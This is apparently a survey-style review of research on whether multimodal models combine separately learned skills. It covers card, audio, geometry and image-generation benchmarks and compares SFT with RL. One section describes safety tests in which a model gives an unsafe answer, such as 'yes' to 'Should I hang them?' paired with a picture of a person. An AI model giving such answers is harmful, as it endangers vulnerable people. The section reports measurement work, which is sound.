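On the card-sorting task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified every card correctly when recognition was tested separately. It placed the new card correctly 75.0% of the time when given the correct list of cards, 74.4% with its own list and 57.6% directly from the picture. Because recognition was perfect, multiplying the accuracies of the two skills also gives 75.0%. Accuracy from the picture was therefore about 17 points below every baseline.

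However, the same model had hardly any gap when it added up the cards, with 52.6% for the oracle, 52.8% for the cascade and 51.8% directly. The prompts may explain this. The prompt for sums contained a worked example that went through the cards one by one, and the prompt for sorting did not. When Ontalvilla and colleagues told the model to identify the cards before sorting them, its score rose from 57.6% to 67.9%. A good part of the gap in sorting may therefore come from the model not writing down the cards unless prompted to.

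The size of the gap also depends on how the components are scored. Llama 3.2 11B got both the number and the suit right 82.2% of the time on the sorting cards. But the suit is irrelevant to sorting, and mistaking a 5 for a 6 often doesn't change where the new card goes. Its accuracy was 93.9% when only mistakes that would change the answer were counted. Llama sorted 59.6% of correct lists properly, so the product of the two accuracies is 49.0% with strict scoring and 56.0% with lenient scoring. Its direct score was 44.6%, about 4 points below the strict product and 11 points below the lenient one.

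### Attempts to close the gap

Ontalvilla and colleagues tried a single prompt that told the model which skills to use and in what order. This raised the average score across the tasks for six of the seven models and lowered it for Molmo-7B. The improved scores were usually still below the cascaded scores. LLaVA-Vicuna rose from 16.9% to 28.0%, against 33.0% for the cascade, and Llama rose only from 47.6% to 48.6%, against 67.7%.

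They also read 50 mathematics answers from LLaVA-Mistral where the new prompt had succeeded and the ordinary one had failed. With the ordinary prompt, the model tried to solve the problem directly from the image, and picked up wrong information or reasoned too simply. With the new prompt, it copied out the text first. Because the prompt helped in all of these cases, they show how it can work but not how often it does.

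Fine-tuning gave larger improvements. Ontalvilla and colleagues had Llama solve the text version of each problem, then trained it to give the same solutions when it saw the problem as an image. They kept its wrong solutions too, so that the training wouldn't teach it to reason better. Training on science questions raised its direct score on the easier of two science benchmarks from 69.2% to 79.9%, still well below its cascaded score of 94.7%. Training on card sums raised its score on sums from 11.3% to 71.9%, above its cascaded score of 44.2%.

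The result on sums is too good to come from better composition alone. Before the training, Llama got only 62.1% when given the correct cards as text. A model that had only learned to connect its card recognition to its existing arithmetic should not do much better than that. The training probably also made it better at applying the rules, or at this format, despite the effort to avoid this.

The benefits of training on one task carried over unevenly to others. Training on sums raised the sorting score from 44.6% to 60.6%, but training on sorting raised the score on sums only to 14.4%. Training on counting lowered the score on sums to 1.3%.

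### Two questions in one recording

Audio models have similar trouble. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, made recordings in which one spoken question follows another. The two differ in background noise, in the speaker's gender or in the speaker's emotion. In the combined task, a model has to answer only the question that matches a written cue, for example the one with birdsong behind it. Liu and colleagues tested four open models and measured the parts separately:

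- Recognition: name the background sound, gender or emotion for both questions.
- Selection: say whether the first or second question matches the cue.
- Answering: answer both questions, with no cue.

Accuracy was lower in the combined task than in plain answering in 39 of 40 settings, and the average fall was 26.7 points. It was about 37 points for mathematics and 16 for factual questions, where accuracy had less room to fall because the models got only about a third right in plain answering. Transcription also got worse in 39 of 40 settings.

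The 26.7 points are the fall from answering alone, so they include the cases where the model picked the wrong question. A product baseline can account for these. Take Qwen2.5-Omni on mathematics with a background sound 20 decibels quieter than the speech, which makes the speech clear but the cue faint. It selected the right question 75.5% of the time and answered 83.5% of questions correctly:

$$0.755 \times 0.835 \approx 0.63$$

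The observed score was 40.5%. Overlapping errors can't explain the difference, because the model must have had both skills right on at least 59% of the items. This is fairly strong evidence that this model has a composition gap.

The same calculation for the other mathematics settings gives a more mixed picture. These are averages over the five kinds of cue:

| Model | Answering alone | Selection × answering | Combined task | Gap from the product |
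|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 80.5% | 63.6% | 43.7% | 19.9 points |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 85.2% | 60.2% | 65.1% | −4.9 points |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 80.2% | 57.4% | 33.0% | 24.4 points |

Across the four models, the fall of 37 points shrinks to a gap of about 14. MiniCPM-o has no gap. It may be better at following the right speaker than at reporting whether that speaker came first or second, and in the selection test it did lean towards the second question, especially when the cue was faint. The combined task is also easier in one respect, because the model has to answer one question instead of two. This would make the product too low for all four models, so the gaps for the other three could be larger than they look.

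Selection is itself a case of binding, since the model has to connect a voice to a position. Qwen2.5-Omni named the speakers' gender correctly 95.4% of the time on the mathematics recordings. If its errors on the two speakers were independent, it had both right about 91% of the time, which should be enough to pick the correct speaker. But it did so only 76.7% of the time. If selection counts as a component skill, the product baseline already includes this low score, so comparing against the baseline doesn't reveal the failure.

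The emotion results have the opposite problem. The same model named emotions correctly 35.5% of the time, barely better than guessing among three options, but picked the right speaker by emotion 72.7% of the time. Naming an emotion seems to be harder than deciding which of two people sounds angrier, so a baseline taken from the naming test would be far too low.

### The answer may be right but in the wrong place

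Liu and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. A strict parser accepted only text inside the required tags, while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, searched the whole response for the intended answer. The figures so far use the second, more lenient method.

| Mathematics questions | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, faint background cue, answering alone | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, faint background cue, combined task | 28.7% | 40.5% |
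| MiniCPM-o, gender cue, answering alone | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| MiniCPM-o, gender cue, combined task | 26.3% | 93.3% |

Qwen2.5-Omni used the tags properly but often put its whole calculation between them, which the strict parser marked wrong. Its gap from the product is 34 points with strict scoring and 23 with lenient scoring. The combined task lowers MiniCPM-o's score by 62 points with strict scoring but raises it by 5 with lenient scoring, the only increase among the 40 settings. With strict scoring, the average fall across all settings would have been about 36 points instead of 26.7.

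Both methods give almost the same scores when these models only have to answer, so checking the component test would not reveal the problem. MiniCPM-o followed the required format in 93% of its responses on the separate tasks and 55% on the combined ones. Failing to follow a format matters if a program has to read the answers, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can combine hearing with arithmetic.

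Format can also make a remedy look better than it is. Liu and colleagues prompted the models to find the matching speaker, recover the question and then answer it. MiniCPM-o's average in mathematics rose by 42 points with strict scoring but fell by 2 with lenient scoring, so the prompt had mainly improved its use of the tags. With lenient scoring, Qwen2.5-Omni fell by 11 points in mathematics and MiMo-Audio rose by 21. All four models improved on factual questions, by 2 to 15 points.

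### When the model knows every fact

Testers don't need to multiply accuracies if they use only facts the model has already identified. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine open audio-visual models roughly 4,000 four-option questions on single facts in videos. They kept the facts that all nine models got right and used them to build about 5,000 questions that need two or three steps and both sound and vision. They removed questions that a model could answer from one cue or from common sense.

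The models averaged 94.7% on the original single-fact questions, 64.1% on two-step questions and 62.3% on three-step questions. Qwen3-Omni-30B did best on the two-step and three-step questions, with 75.2% and 76.0%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B did worst, with 37.4% and 30.0%.

Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this. If the models pick an option at random whenever they can't identify the right fact, only about 2% of their correct single-fact answers were luck. A bigger difference is that a single-fact question lists the right fact among its options, so the model only has to recognise it. In a two-step question, the model must work out which facts it needs and find them in the video without that help.

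It is also unclear how hard the reasoning is, because Cheng and colleagues tested the facts separately but not the reasoning. A model could get both facts right, that someone arrived at noon and that the film lasted two hours, and still miscalculate when the film ended. Cheng and colleagues could have given the models the correct facts as text to measure how much of the 36-point shortfall remains when there is nothing to see or hear. Reasoning probably accounts for some of the shortfall, since text-only training improved one of these models' scores on other audio-visual benchmarks.

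Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, included such a check, although with artificial and much simpler questions. A typical item has three facts, such as "Erin is friendly", and a rule that anyone with all three properties is also clean. The rule is always in text. The facts can be in text, in speech or in a simple diagram, either all in one form or with one fact in each. Four small open models averaged:

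| Where the three facts are | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in text | 94.6% |
| All in speech | 82.4% |
| All in diagrams | 73.2% |
| One in each | 52.0% |

The 94.6% shows that the models could apply the rule. If they were simply worse at picking up facts from speech and diagrams, the mixed version should fall somewhere between the best and worst single form. Suppose the model has independent chances v, s and t of picking up a fact from a diagram, from speech and from text. The scores on the first three versions are then $t^3$, $s^3$ and $v^3$, and the expected score on the mixed version is

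$$v\,s\,t = \sqrt[3]{v^3 s^3 t^3}$$

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored 87.5% with diagrams and 98.8% with both speech and text, this calculation gives about 95%, but the model scored 49.9% on the mixed version. The calculation ignores guessing, but correcting for it could not explain a 45-point gap. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79.1% on the mixed version, barely below its 80.0% with diagrams, so not all small models have this problem.

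In a variant where all but one of the facts were distractions, Wang and colleagues had three of the models list all the facts first and then reason from the list. All three scored substantially higher. As with the playing cards, these models often had the skills but did not use them in sequence without help.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Together they suggest that someone may be thinking of suicide. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice harm that appears only in the combination, using 8,187 pairs of images and texts. People labelled each image, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on something harmful, but for a purpose such as education.

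The paper plots detailed results for five models. These models labelled about 90% of image-text pairs correctly when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between about 20% and 55% when the image and text were each safe and the pair was unsafe. In 34% of the wrong judgements about pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly.

Palaskar and colleagues take the 34% as a clear failure to combine information from the two sources. But it is a share of the errors, so for a model that labels 65% of the pairs correctly, it would be about 12% of all pairs. The labels are also not steps towards the answer in the way a list of cards is. Knowing that the rooftop and the remark are each "safe" does not help a model conclude that the pair is unsafe. It needs to recognise the rooftop, understand the remark and know why the two together are worrying, and none of the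 labels tests whether it knows why.

The product baseline fails here for a related reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 72.2% of the images and 80.6% of the texts correctly, which gives a product of 58.2%, but it labelled 65.4% of the pairs correctly. Of the six models with all three scores, all but GPT-4o beat the product. A model can do this without being good at combining, because an openly dangerous text makes the pair unsafe whatever the image shows, so the model can label many pairs correctly while misjudging the image.

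Some newer models took a simpler version of the test, in which borderline pairs count as safe. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, tied for the best F1 score, 74.6%. F1 combines how many unsafe pairs a model catches with how often its warnings are right. Human annotators scored 91.0%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the correct label. The models' scores cover all kinds of pairs, so they do not show how often the models miss a danger that only the combination reveals. Asking GPT-4o to analyze the image, the text and the pair separately raised its F1 score on the three-label task from 45.8% to 54.4%, but the same approach made no real difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

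Describing the image in words is a closer equivalent of oracle inference. *MSTS* (2025) did this for 400 English prompts that are dangerous only because of the image. One prompt pairs the question "Should I hang them?" with a picture of a person. MiniCPM-2.6, a small open model, answered yes when given the picture and no when given the description, and it was safer on text overall. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in both forms. Counting only unsafe answers probably understates MiniCPM-2.6's gap, because 9.0% of its responses to the prompts with pictures were safe only by accident, compared with 2.3% for text.

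Even a model that recognises the danger may judge the situation safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) used 60 pairs of inputs to ask three models what an image showed and whether the situation was safe. The models answered the question about the image correctly for 48 to 51 pairs, but got both safety verdicts right for only 15 to 28. Tossing a coin for each input would get about 15 pairs right. The models judged an unsafe image safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they had described the image correctly.

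These models retained some of the information. Given a random safe input and a random unsafe one, they assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe 77% to 83% of the time. Many wrong verdicts arose because both probabilities fell on the same side of 50%. A different cut-off might correct some of them without making the models better at combining images with text.

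## What happens when the skills are trained separately and tested together?

Researchers can also train a pretrained model on skill A and skill B separately, then test it on questions that need both. Because they choose the added training data, they can ensure that it contains no such questions, although the pretraining data still might.

The model's score before the added training is therefore an essential control. Suppose a model gets 60% of the combined questions right after training on the separate skills. If it got 10% before, the training helped a lot, but if it got 60%, the training added nothing, and if it got 80%, the training did harm. Even a large gain does not prove that the model learned to combine the skills. A model that could already combine them will do better once it makes fewer mistakes in each, so the scores on the separate skills also matter.

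### Areas and positions

*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a benchmark called ComPABench. For the geometry skill, the model adds up the areas of shapes with labelled dimensions. For the spatial skill, it finds the shape nearest to a target shape on a grid and names its cell. The combined question asks for the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. Every question has one version that describes the shapes in text and another that shows them in an image. There are 4,000 training items for each separate skill in each version, and 500 test items for each type of question.

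Li and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions or reinforcement learning (RL) with eight attempts at each question. Accuracy on the combined questions was:

| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| SFT | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
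| RL | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |
| SFT, then RL | | | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The first row shows that the 7B model scored 2.2% on text because it lost an ability it mostly or partly had, rather than because it failed to learn the combination.

It is less clear what that ability was, because a model can do fairly well without comparing any distances. Each item has two to six shapes. With two shapes, the target's only neighbour is the nearest one, and with six, a random choice is right a fifth of the time. If all five numbers of shapes are equally common, a model that adds the target's area to that of a random other shape gets

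$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 46\%$$

of the answers right. The original models were already accurate on the separate text tasks, so they probably did better than choose at random, but their combined scores do not show it. The scores of 81.2% and 93.0% after RL are well above this level and are good evidence of composition in text. The 31.2% on images is not.

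### Describing the image first

Li and colleagues tried two additions to RL on images. The first made the model describe the image in words before reasoning. The second, a progress reward, gave credit for correct intermediate results, such as a distance or the area of one shape. The table gives the 7B model's scores, with the product of the two separate scores as the baseline for the composition gap:

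| Training | Areas | Positions | Product | Combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 74.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 31.2% | 30.9 points |
| RL with descriptions | 87.4% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 45.9 points |
| RL with progress rewards | 76.0% | 85.8% | 65.2% | 39.6% | 25.6 points |
| RL with both | 73.8% | 88.4% | 65.2% | 52.8% | 12.4 points |

Descriptions alone made the model much better at areas but did not help it with combined questions, where its score fell from 31.2% to 28.0%, a drop small enough to be chance with 500 questions. With both additions, the combined score rose by more than 20 points while the product hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from using the two skills together. The 3B model reached 28.6% with both additions.

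The product is only a rough guide. The area task can involve six shapes and the combined task only two, which makes the product too low, but an image with both a grid and dimensions may be harder to read, which would make it too high. Progress rewards also require a program that has the correct intermediate results, which are easy to get for generated shapes and much harder to get for ordinary photographs.

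### From text to images

ComPABench also tests whether a skill learned in text carries over to images. After SFT on text, the 7B model got 99.8% of the position questions right in text but only 4.2% in images. It got 16.2% of the area questions right in images. After RL on text, its image scores were 5.2% on position and 28.0% on area, compared with the 20.8% the original model seems to have scored on area.

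Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine reasoning with vision. For positions, though, the models probably lacked one of the skills to be combined. A model that could read the shapes' cells but chose one of the other shapes at random would be right at least 20% of the time. Scores of 4% or 5% suggest that the models could not read the cells at all, or that they numbered them differently from the test. Training on images mostly fixed this, since the 7B model then scored 83.2% with RL.

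Practising in text first made later RL training on images more effective. The 3B model reached 64.4% on positions with text practice and 49.6% without it. For SFT on the 7B model, the difference was only about two points. A larger benefit for RL makes sense, because SFT's worked solutions already show the model how to solve the problem, while in RL it has to discover this for itself.

### When the question changes

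In another test, the models trained on images had to find the largest area instead of the total, or the farthest shape instead of the nearest. In the combined version, they had to give the area of the target or of the farthest shape, whichever was larger.

| Changed question | SFT, 3B | SFT, 7B | RL, 3B | RL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest area | 1.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Farthest shape | 74.2% | 27.8% | 44.0% | 83.8% |
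| Combined | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% |

RL with descriptions and progress rewards raised the combined scores to 38.0% and 52.8%. These results are weaker evidence of composition than they look. If the shapes' sizes are random, the target is larger than the farthest shape about half the time, so a model could get about 50% by always giving the target's area.

The scores on the largest area are more informative. Finding the largest area should be easier than finding the total, because both require the area of each shape and only the total requires adding them. A model that scores 1.4% on this task has probably learned to give the total regardless of the question. The 7B model's 27.8% on the farthest shape may have a similar cause, since "nearest" and "farthest" have the same answer when there are only two shapes.

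### Does SFT memorise and RL generalise?

The title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is a common summary of this contrast. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text and an image version. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was tested on ones such as "left". Other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

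| Test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

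The pattern is the same in all six tests, though the size of the changes varies a lot. RL's gains with the new card rule are only 3 to 3.5 points. In the new cities, the percentages match 3 successes on 18 routes at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL, so the fall after SFT may be a single route.

The starting model had already had some SFT, so these results compare more SFT with a switch to RL. On the text version of the card game, RL without any SFT failed completely because the original model's rambling answers produced no usable reward signal. RL also failed to fix a model that had had too much SFT. Most of these tests change a rule or the appearance of the images, so they are only indirect evidence about combining two skills.

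Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the problem is the training data. If every training prompt gives the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still get everything right. They tested this in text with a version of the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In a "fake" test, the prompt gave a new rule but the grader still applied the old one. After SFT on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% on the fake card test, almost the same as its 71% on the original game. It could still play the game well, but it ignored the new instructions. (Qwen2.5-7B was an exception on cards, with 1% on the fake test.)

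They then varied the rules during training, added worked reasoning to the examples, or did both. Llama's scores on the card game were:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
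| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the instructions, but helped little with the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, which also introduces larger numbers. Worked reasoning helped with both. RL still did best with five cards, where the model has to combine more numbers than it did in training.

This is strong evidence that SFT can do more than memorise, but it does not show that RL is unnecessary. The worked solutions came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models learned from a model that RL had already improved. Lin and colleagues also chose the saved version of each model that scored best on the tests, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

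Later replies also suggest that the training conditions matter. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance in other domains can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve with more training, so a test after a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. They also found that training on low-quality solutions harms generalisation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL in vision-language models.

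### A missing skill or a fixed way of answering?

The fake test suggests another explanation for the 2.2% in ComPABench. The SFT model had seen only two kinds of question, each with its own form of solution. It may have answered the combined question in one of these forms, even if it could have combined the skills under a different prompt.

The model probably did not just add up all the areas, because that would give the right answer whenever there are only two shapes, which is about a fifth of the items if the numbers of shapes are equally common. It may have named a cell, or followed one of the learned solutions and stopped too early. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports similar mistakes in other tests, where SFT models often reproduced familiar structures when they got new combinations wrong.

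Li and colleagues could check this by grading each wrong answer as if the question had been one of the two from training. They could also continue SFT with a few differently worded questions that need neither skill. If the combined score quickly returned to 46%, the model would have kept its ability to combine the skills. Without such checks, the 2.2% is good evidence that narrow SFT can make a model unusable for combined questions, but weak evidence that SFT destroys the ability to combine. For the same reason, some of RL's advantage may come from preserving the model's original way of answering.

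### Is separate practice enough?

RL on separate skills does not always work as well as it did on ComPABench's text questions. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills and tested it on problems that need both. The separate skills often improved a lot, and accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Most scores on the combined problems rose by about 6 points or less, although two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points.

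Some of these problems need more than the two skills, however. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of these polynomials:

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$
$$x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is $x^2+1$, which has no real roots, so a model that looked for real roots shared by both polynomials would find none. To succeed, it has to know or work out that the method for integers also applies to polynomials, which is arguably a new rule. Sun and colleagues chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill after the other, so the low scores on them are weak evidence about simpler combinations.

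*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results for programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, a model solved 60% to 70% of the problems for several unseen pairs of skills, up from almost none. The paper suggests that code is easier to combine because a model can join two modules without inventing a new method.

The number of steps in the training tasks matters too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Training on single operations did little to improve accuracy on sequences that mixed the two. Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences and generally kept or improved accuracy on single operations.

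They give a bound on how often a model that learned single steps can fail on a longer task:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate on single steps as they occur in training. $C_T$ measures how much more often a situation can arise over the T steps of the combined task than in single-step training, and under the paper's assumptions it is at least T. With 30 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound guarantees at best that the model fails no more than 30% of the time. The guarantee can be much weaker if a situation is rare in training. If every combined task includes a situation that made up only 0.1% of training, $C_T$ is at least 1,000. A model that always fails in that situation could have an error rate of 0.1% in training and still fail every combined task. The bound does not predict that this will happen, but it shows why nearly perfect separate skills do not guarantee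 success on the combined task.

Practice on small combinations seems to help with larger ones. Zhao and colleagues found this for writing when they fine-tuned models on texts that combine a few of the skills from Skill-Mix (*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, 2024). *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. An 8B model trained with RL on these pairs reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after RL on single problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. Both studies tested larger combinations after practice in combining, so they answer a different question from ComPABench, where the models never practised combining.

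### Does RL create combinations or make them more likely?

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can teach a model new skills, not just make its existing solutions more common. Some doubt this because RL can reward only what a model produces. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model functions that change a string of letters, then used RL on compositions of two functions. The model learned to handle unseen pairs and longer compositions. Training it to predict the same data word by word did not have this effect, and RL on the single functions alone did not teach it to compose them.

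Work from 2026 supports both views. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) taught versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both, with each method suited to one of two types of problem. After RL on longer problems, the models that knew one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while the model that knew both reached at least 95% by choosing the right one for each problem. The models became better at long chains of steps, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge.

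In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something closer to a new combination. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, so they knew every step it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". During RL, which rewarded only the final answer, the model began to combine such steps, turning "bae" directly into "a", and it later reused many of these combined steps on other problems. Before RL, it had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each, but afterwards it could solve such problems within 16.

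That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much was new. The ordinary solutions to these problems were too long for the model's output limit, so the original model might have solved some of them with more space. Its zero successes also don't prove that it couldn't solve them. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it would still have a 72% chance of failing on all those attempts. However, pretraining contained only single-rule steps, so after RL the model was doing more than repeating complete solutions from that data.

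RL probably builds new combinations most easily when the model already produces parts of them often enough to earn some reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. With direct RL, accuracy stayed below 3% even with twice the training budget. When SFT on compositions came first, it brought accuracy to about 40% and RL then raised it to about 50%, so SFT supplied most of the ability to combine in this case.

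The form of the combination also affects its difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unseen structures. It learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before deeply nested ones, and some nested forms remained difficult even when they were no deeper than forms it had mastered.

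## How are unseen combinations tested when the output is an image or a robot's action?

A model that has to draw a picture or move a robot arm can't guess from a list of options, as it can in a multiple-choice test. But its output is harder to score, because there can be many correct answers. For example, many different pictures could show a red car and a green bench. Most image benchmarks use an object detector or another multimodal model to judge the pictures, so the judge's mistakes affect the score. For robots, a simulator or a person checks whether the task is done.

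### From a prompt to a list of checks

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, turned 553 short prompts into checks that a program can run. For a prompt like "a photo of a red car and a green bench", it works like this:

1. A detector that learned from COCO photographs looks for a car and a bench.
2. The program crops the picture to each object and paints the background grey.
3. CLIP picks the colour whose caption, such as "a photo of a red car", best fits the crop.
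4. The picture passes only if both objects are there and both colours are right.

For prompts about number, the program checks that the count of detected objects is exactly right, and for prompts about position, it compares the centres of the boxes around them. In 2023, on 1,200 images, it agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, nearly as often as two annotators agreed with each other (88%). Its known errors included misidentifying the colours of objects with holes, because the crop can include some of the background.

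*T2I-CompBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the image-text model BLIP to check colours, shapes and textures in generated images. If the prompt is for a green bench and a red car, BLIP answers "a green bench?" and "a red car?" separately, and the score is the product of its two probabilities for "yes". Separating the questions makes the task easier, but BLIP must still bind each colour to its object to notice when the bench is red and the car green. It did well, but not perfectly, on the ARO items that test this. Some apparent binding failures in the generator may therefore be scoring errors, and BLIP may also pass some pictures in which the colours are swapped.

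### When generators outgrow the scorer

Generators have changed a lot since 2023, and GenEval's detector has not. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people judge each picture from eight generators. These are some of the results:

| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
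| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The errors changed the ranking, with Gemini third according to GenEval and first according to people. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes, and this audit could not find pictures that GenEval had wrongly accepted, but the result is further evidence that GenEval makes errors.

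A scorer that depends on familiar scenes may reject correct pictures of unusual combinations more often than correct pictures of ordinary ones, which would make the generator look unable to combine anything new. For example, dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench.

Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 prompts with three to ten parts, where a part is an object, a property, a number or a relation. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, checks each part separately. If it gives the right answer for part i a probability of $p_i$, the score for a prompt with N parts is

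$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

A correct picture scored higher than an incorrect one in 94.5% of comparisons, so the score ranks pictures well, but it is less good for estimating how many are fully correct. If nine of ten parts have a probability of 1 and the last has 0.1 because the picture shows the wrong colour, the score is still 0.79, while a person would mark the picture wrong. This leniency probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6% with this method and only 31.0% when people graded its pictures. Multiplying the probabilities, as T2I-CompBench does, would give 0.1 here, but a perfect picture could then score too low because probabilities slightly below 1 for each part would add up, like GPT-4o's grading errors in ConceptMix.

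When humans judged the images, Qwen-Image did best, with 35.8% of prompts fully correct and 85.3% of the separate parts right. Kamath and colleagues see the difference as a weakness in composition, but as with ConceptMix, independent errors would explain most of it. If such errors were equally common in prompts of every length, a generator that got 85.3% of parts right would get about 38% of prompts fully right. The scores for separate skills are more informative, because Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time.

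Newer scorers also seem better at comparing generators than at judging single pictures. In *WeGenBench* (2026), the best automatic method ranked generators much as people did, with a correlation of 0.91, but its AUC on pairs of pictures was only 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *UniGenBench++* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.96 between rankings by people and by a Gemini model. But of 168 cases where the two disagreed about a picture, 53% involved composition or relations, which these tests are supposed to measure. *DynEval* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on 40,000 human ratings had trouble with counting and negation. A claim about one particular combination would be safer if people looked at the pictures.

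### A correct picture may not be a new one

For each of colour, shape and texture, T2I-CompBench has 700 training prompts and 300 test prompts. It labels 100 of the test prompts "unseen" because they pair an adjective and a noun that never occur together in the training prompts. This split fairly tests whether fine-tuning on the training prompts helps with other pairs. As with bindings missing from COCO, it gives almost no evidence of whether a generator saw those pairs in its original training. Diffusion models trained from scratch on a known grid of combinations do not have this problem.

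GenEval 2 draws its combinations at random, which produces prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Few web pages are likely to contain that whole scene, but green bagels and metal flamingos certainly exist. If a generator produces the scene correctly, that is decent evidence that it can combine the two objects, but weaker evidence that it could colour a bagel green without any green bagels in its training data.

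A generator can also succeed without using the whole prompt. For example, a generator that ignores the word "yellow" in "a yellow banana" will probably still produce a yellow one. As an equivalent of a blind baseline, testers could remove the colour from the prompt and count how often the images show that colour anyway.

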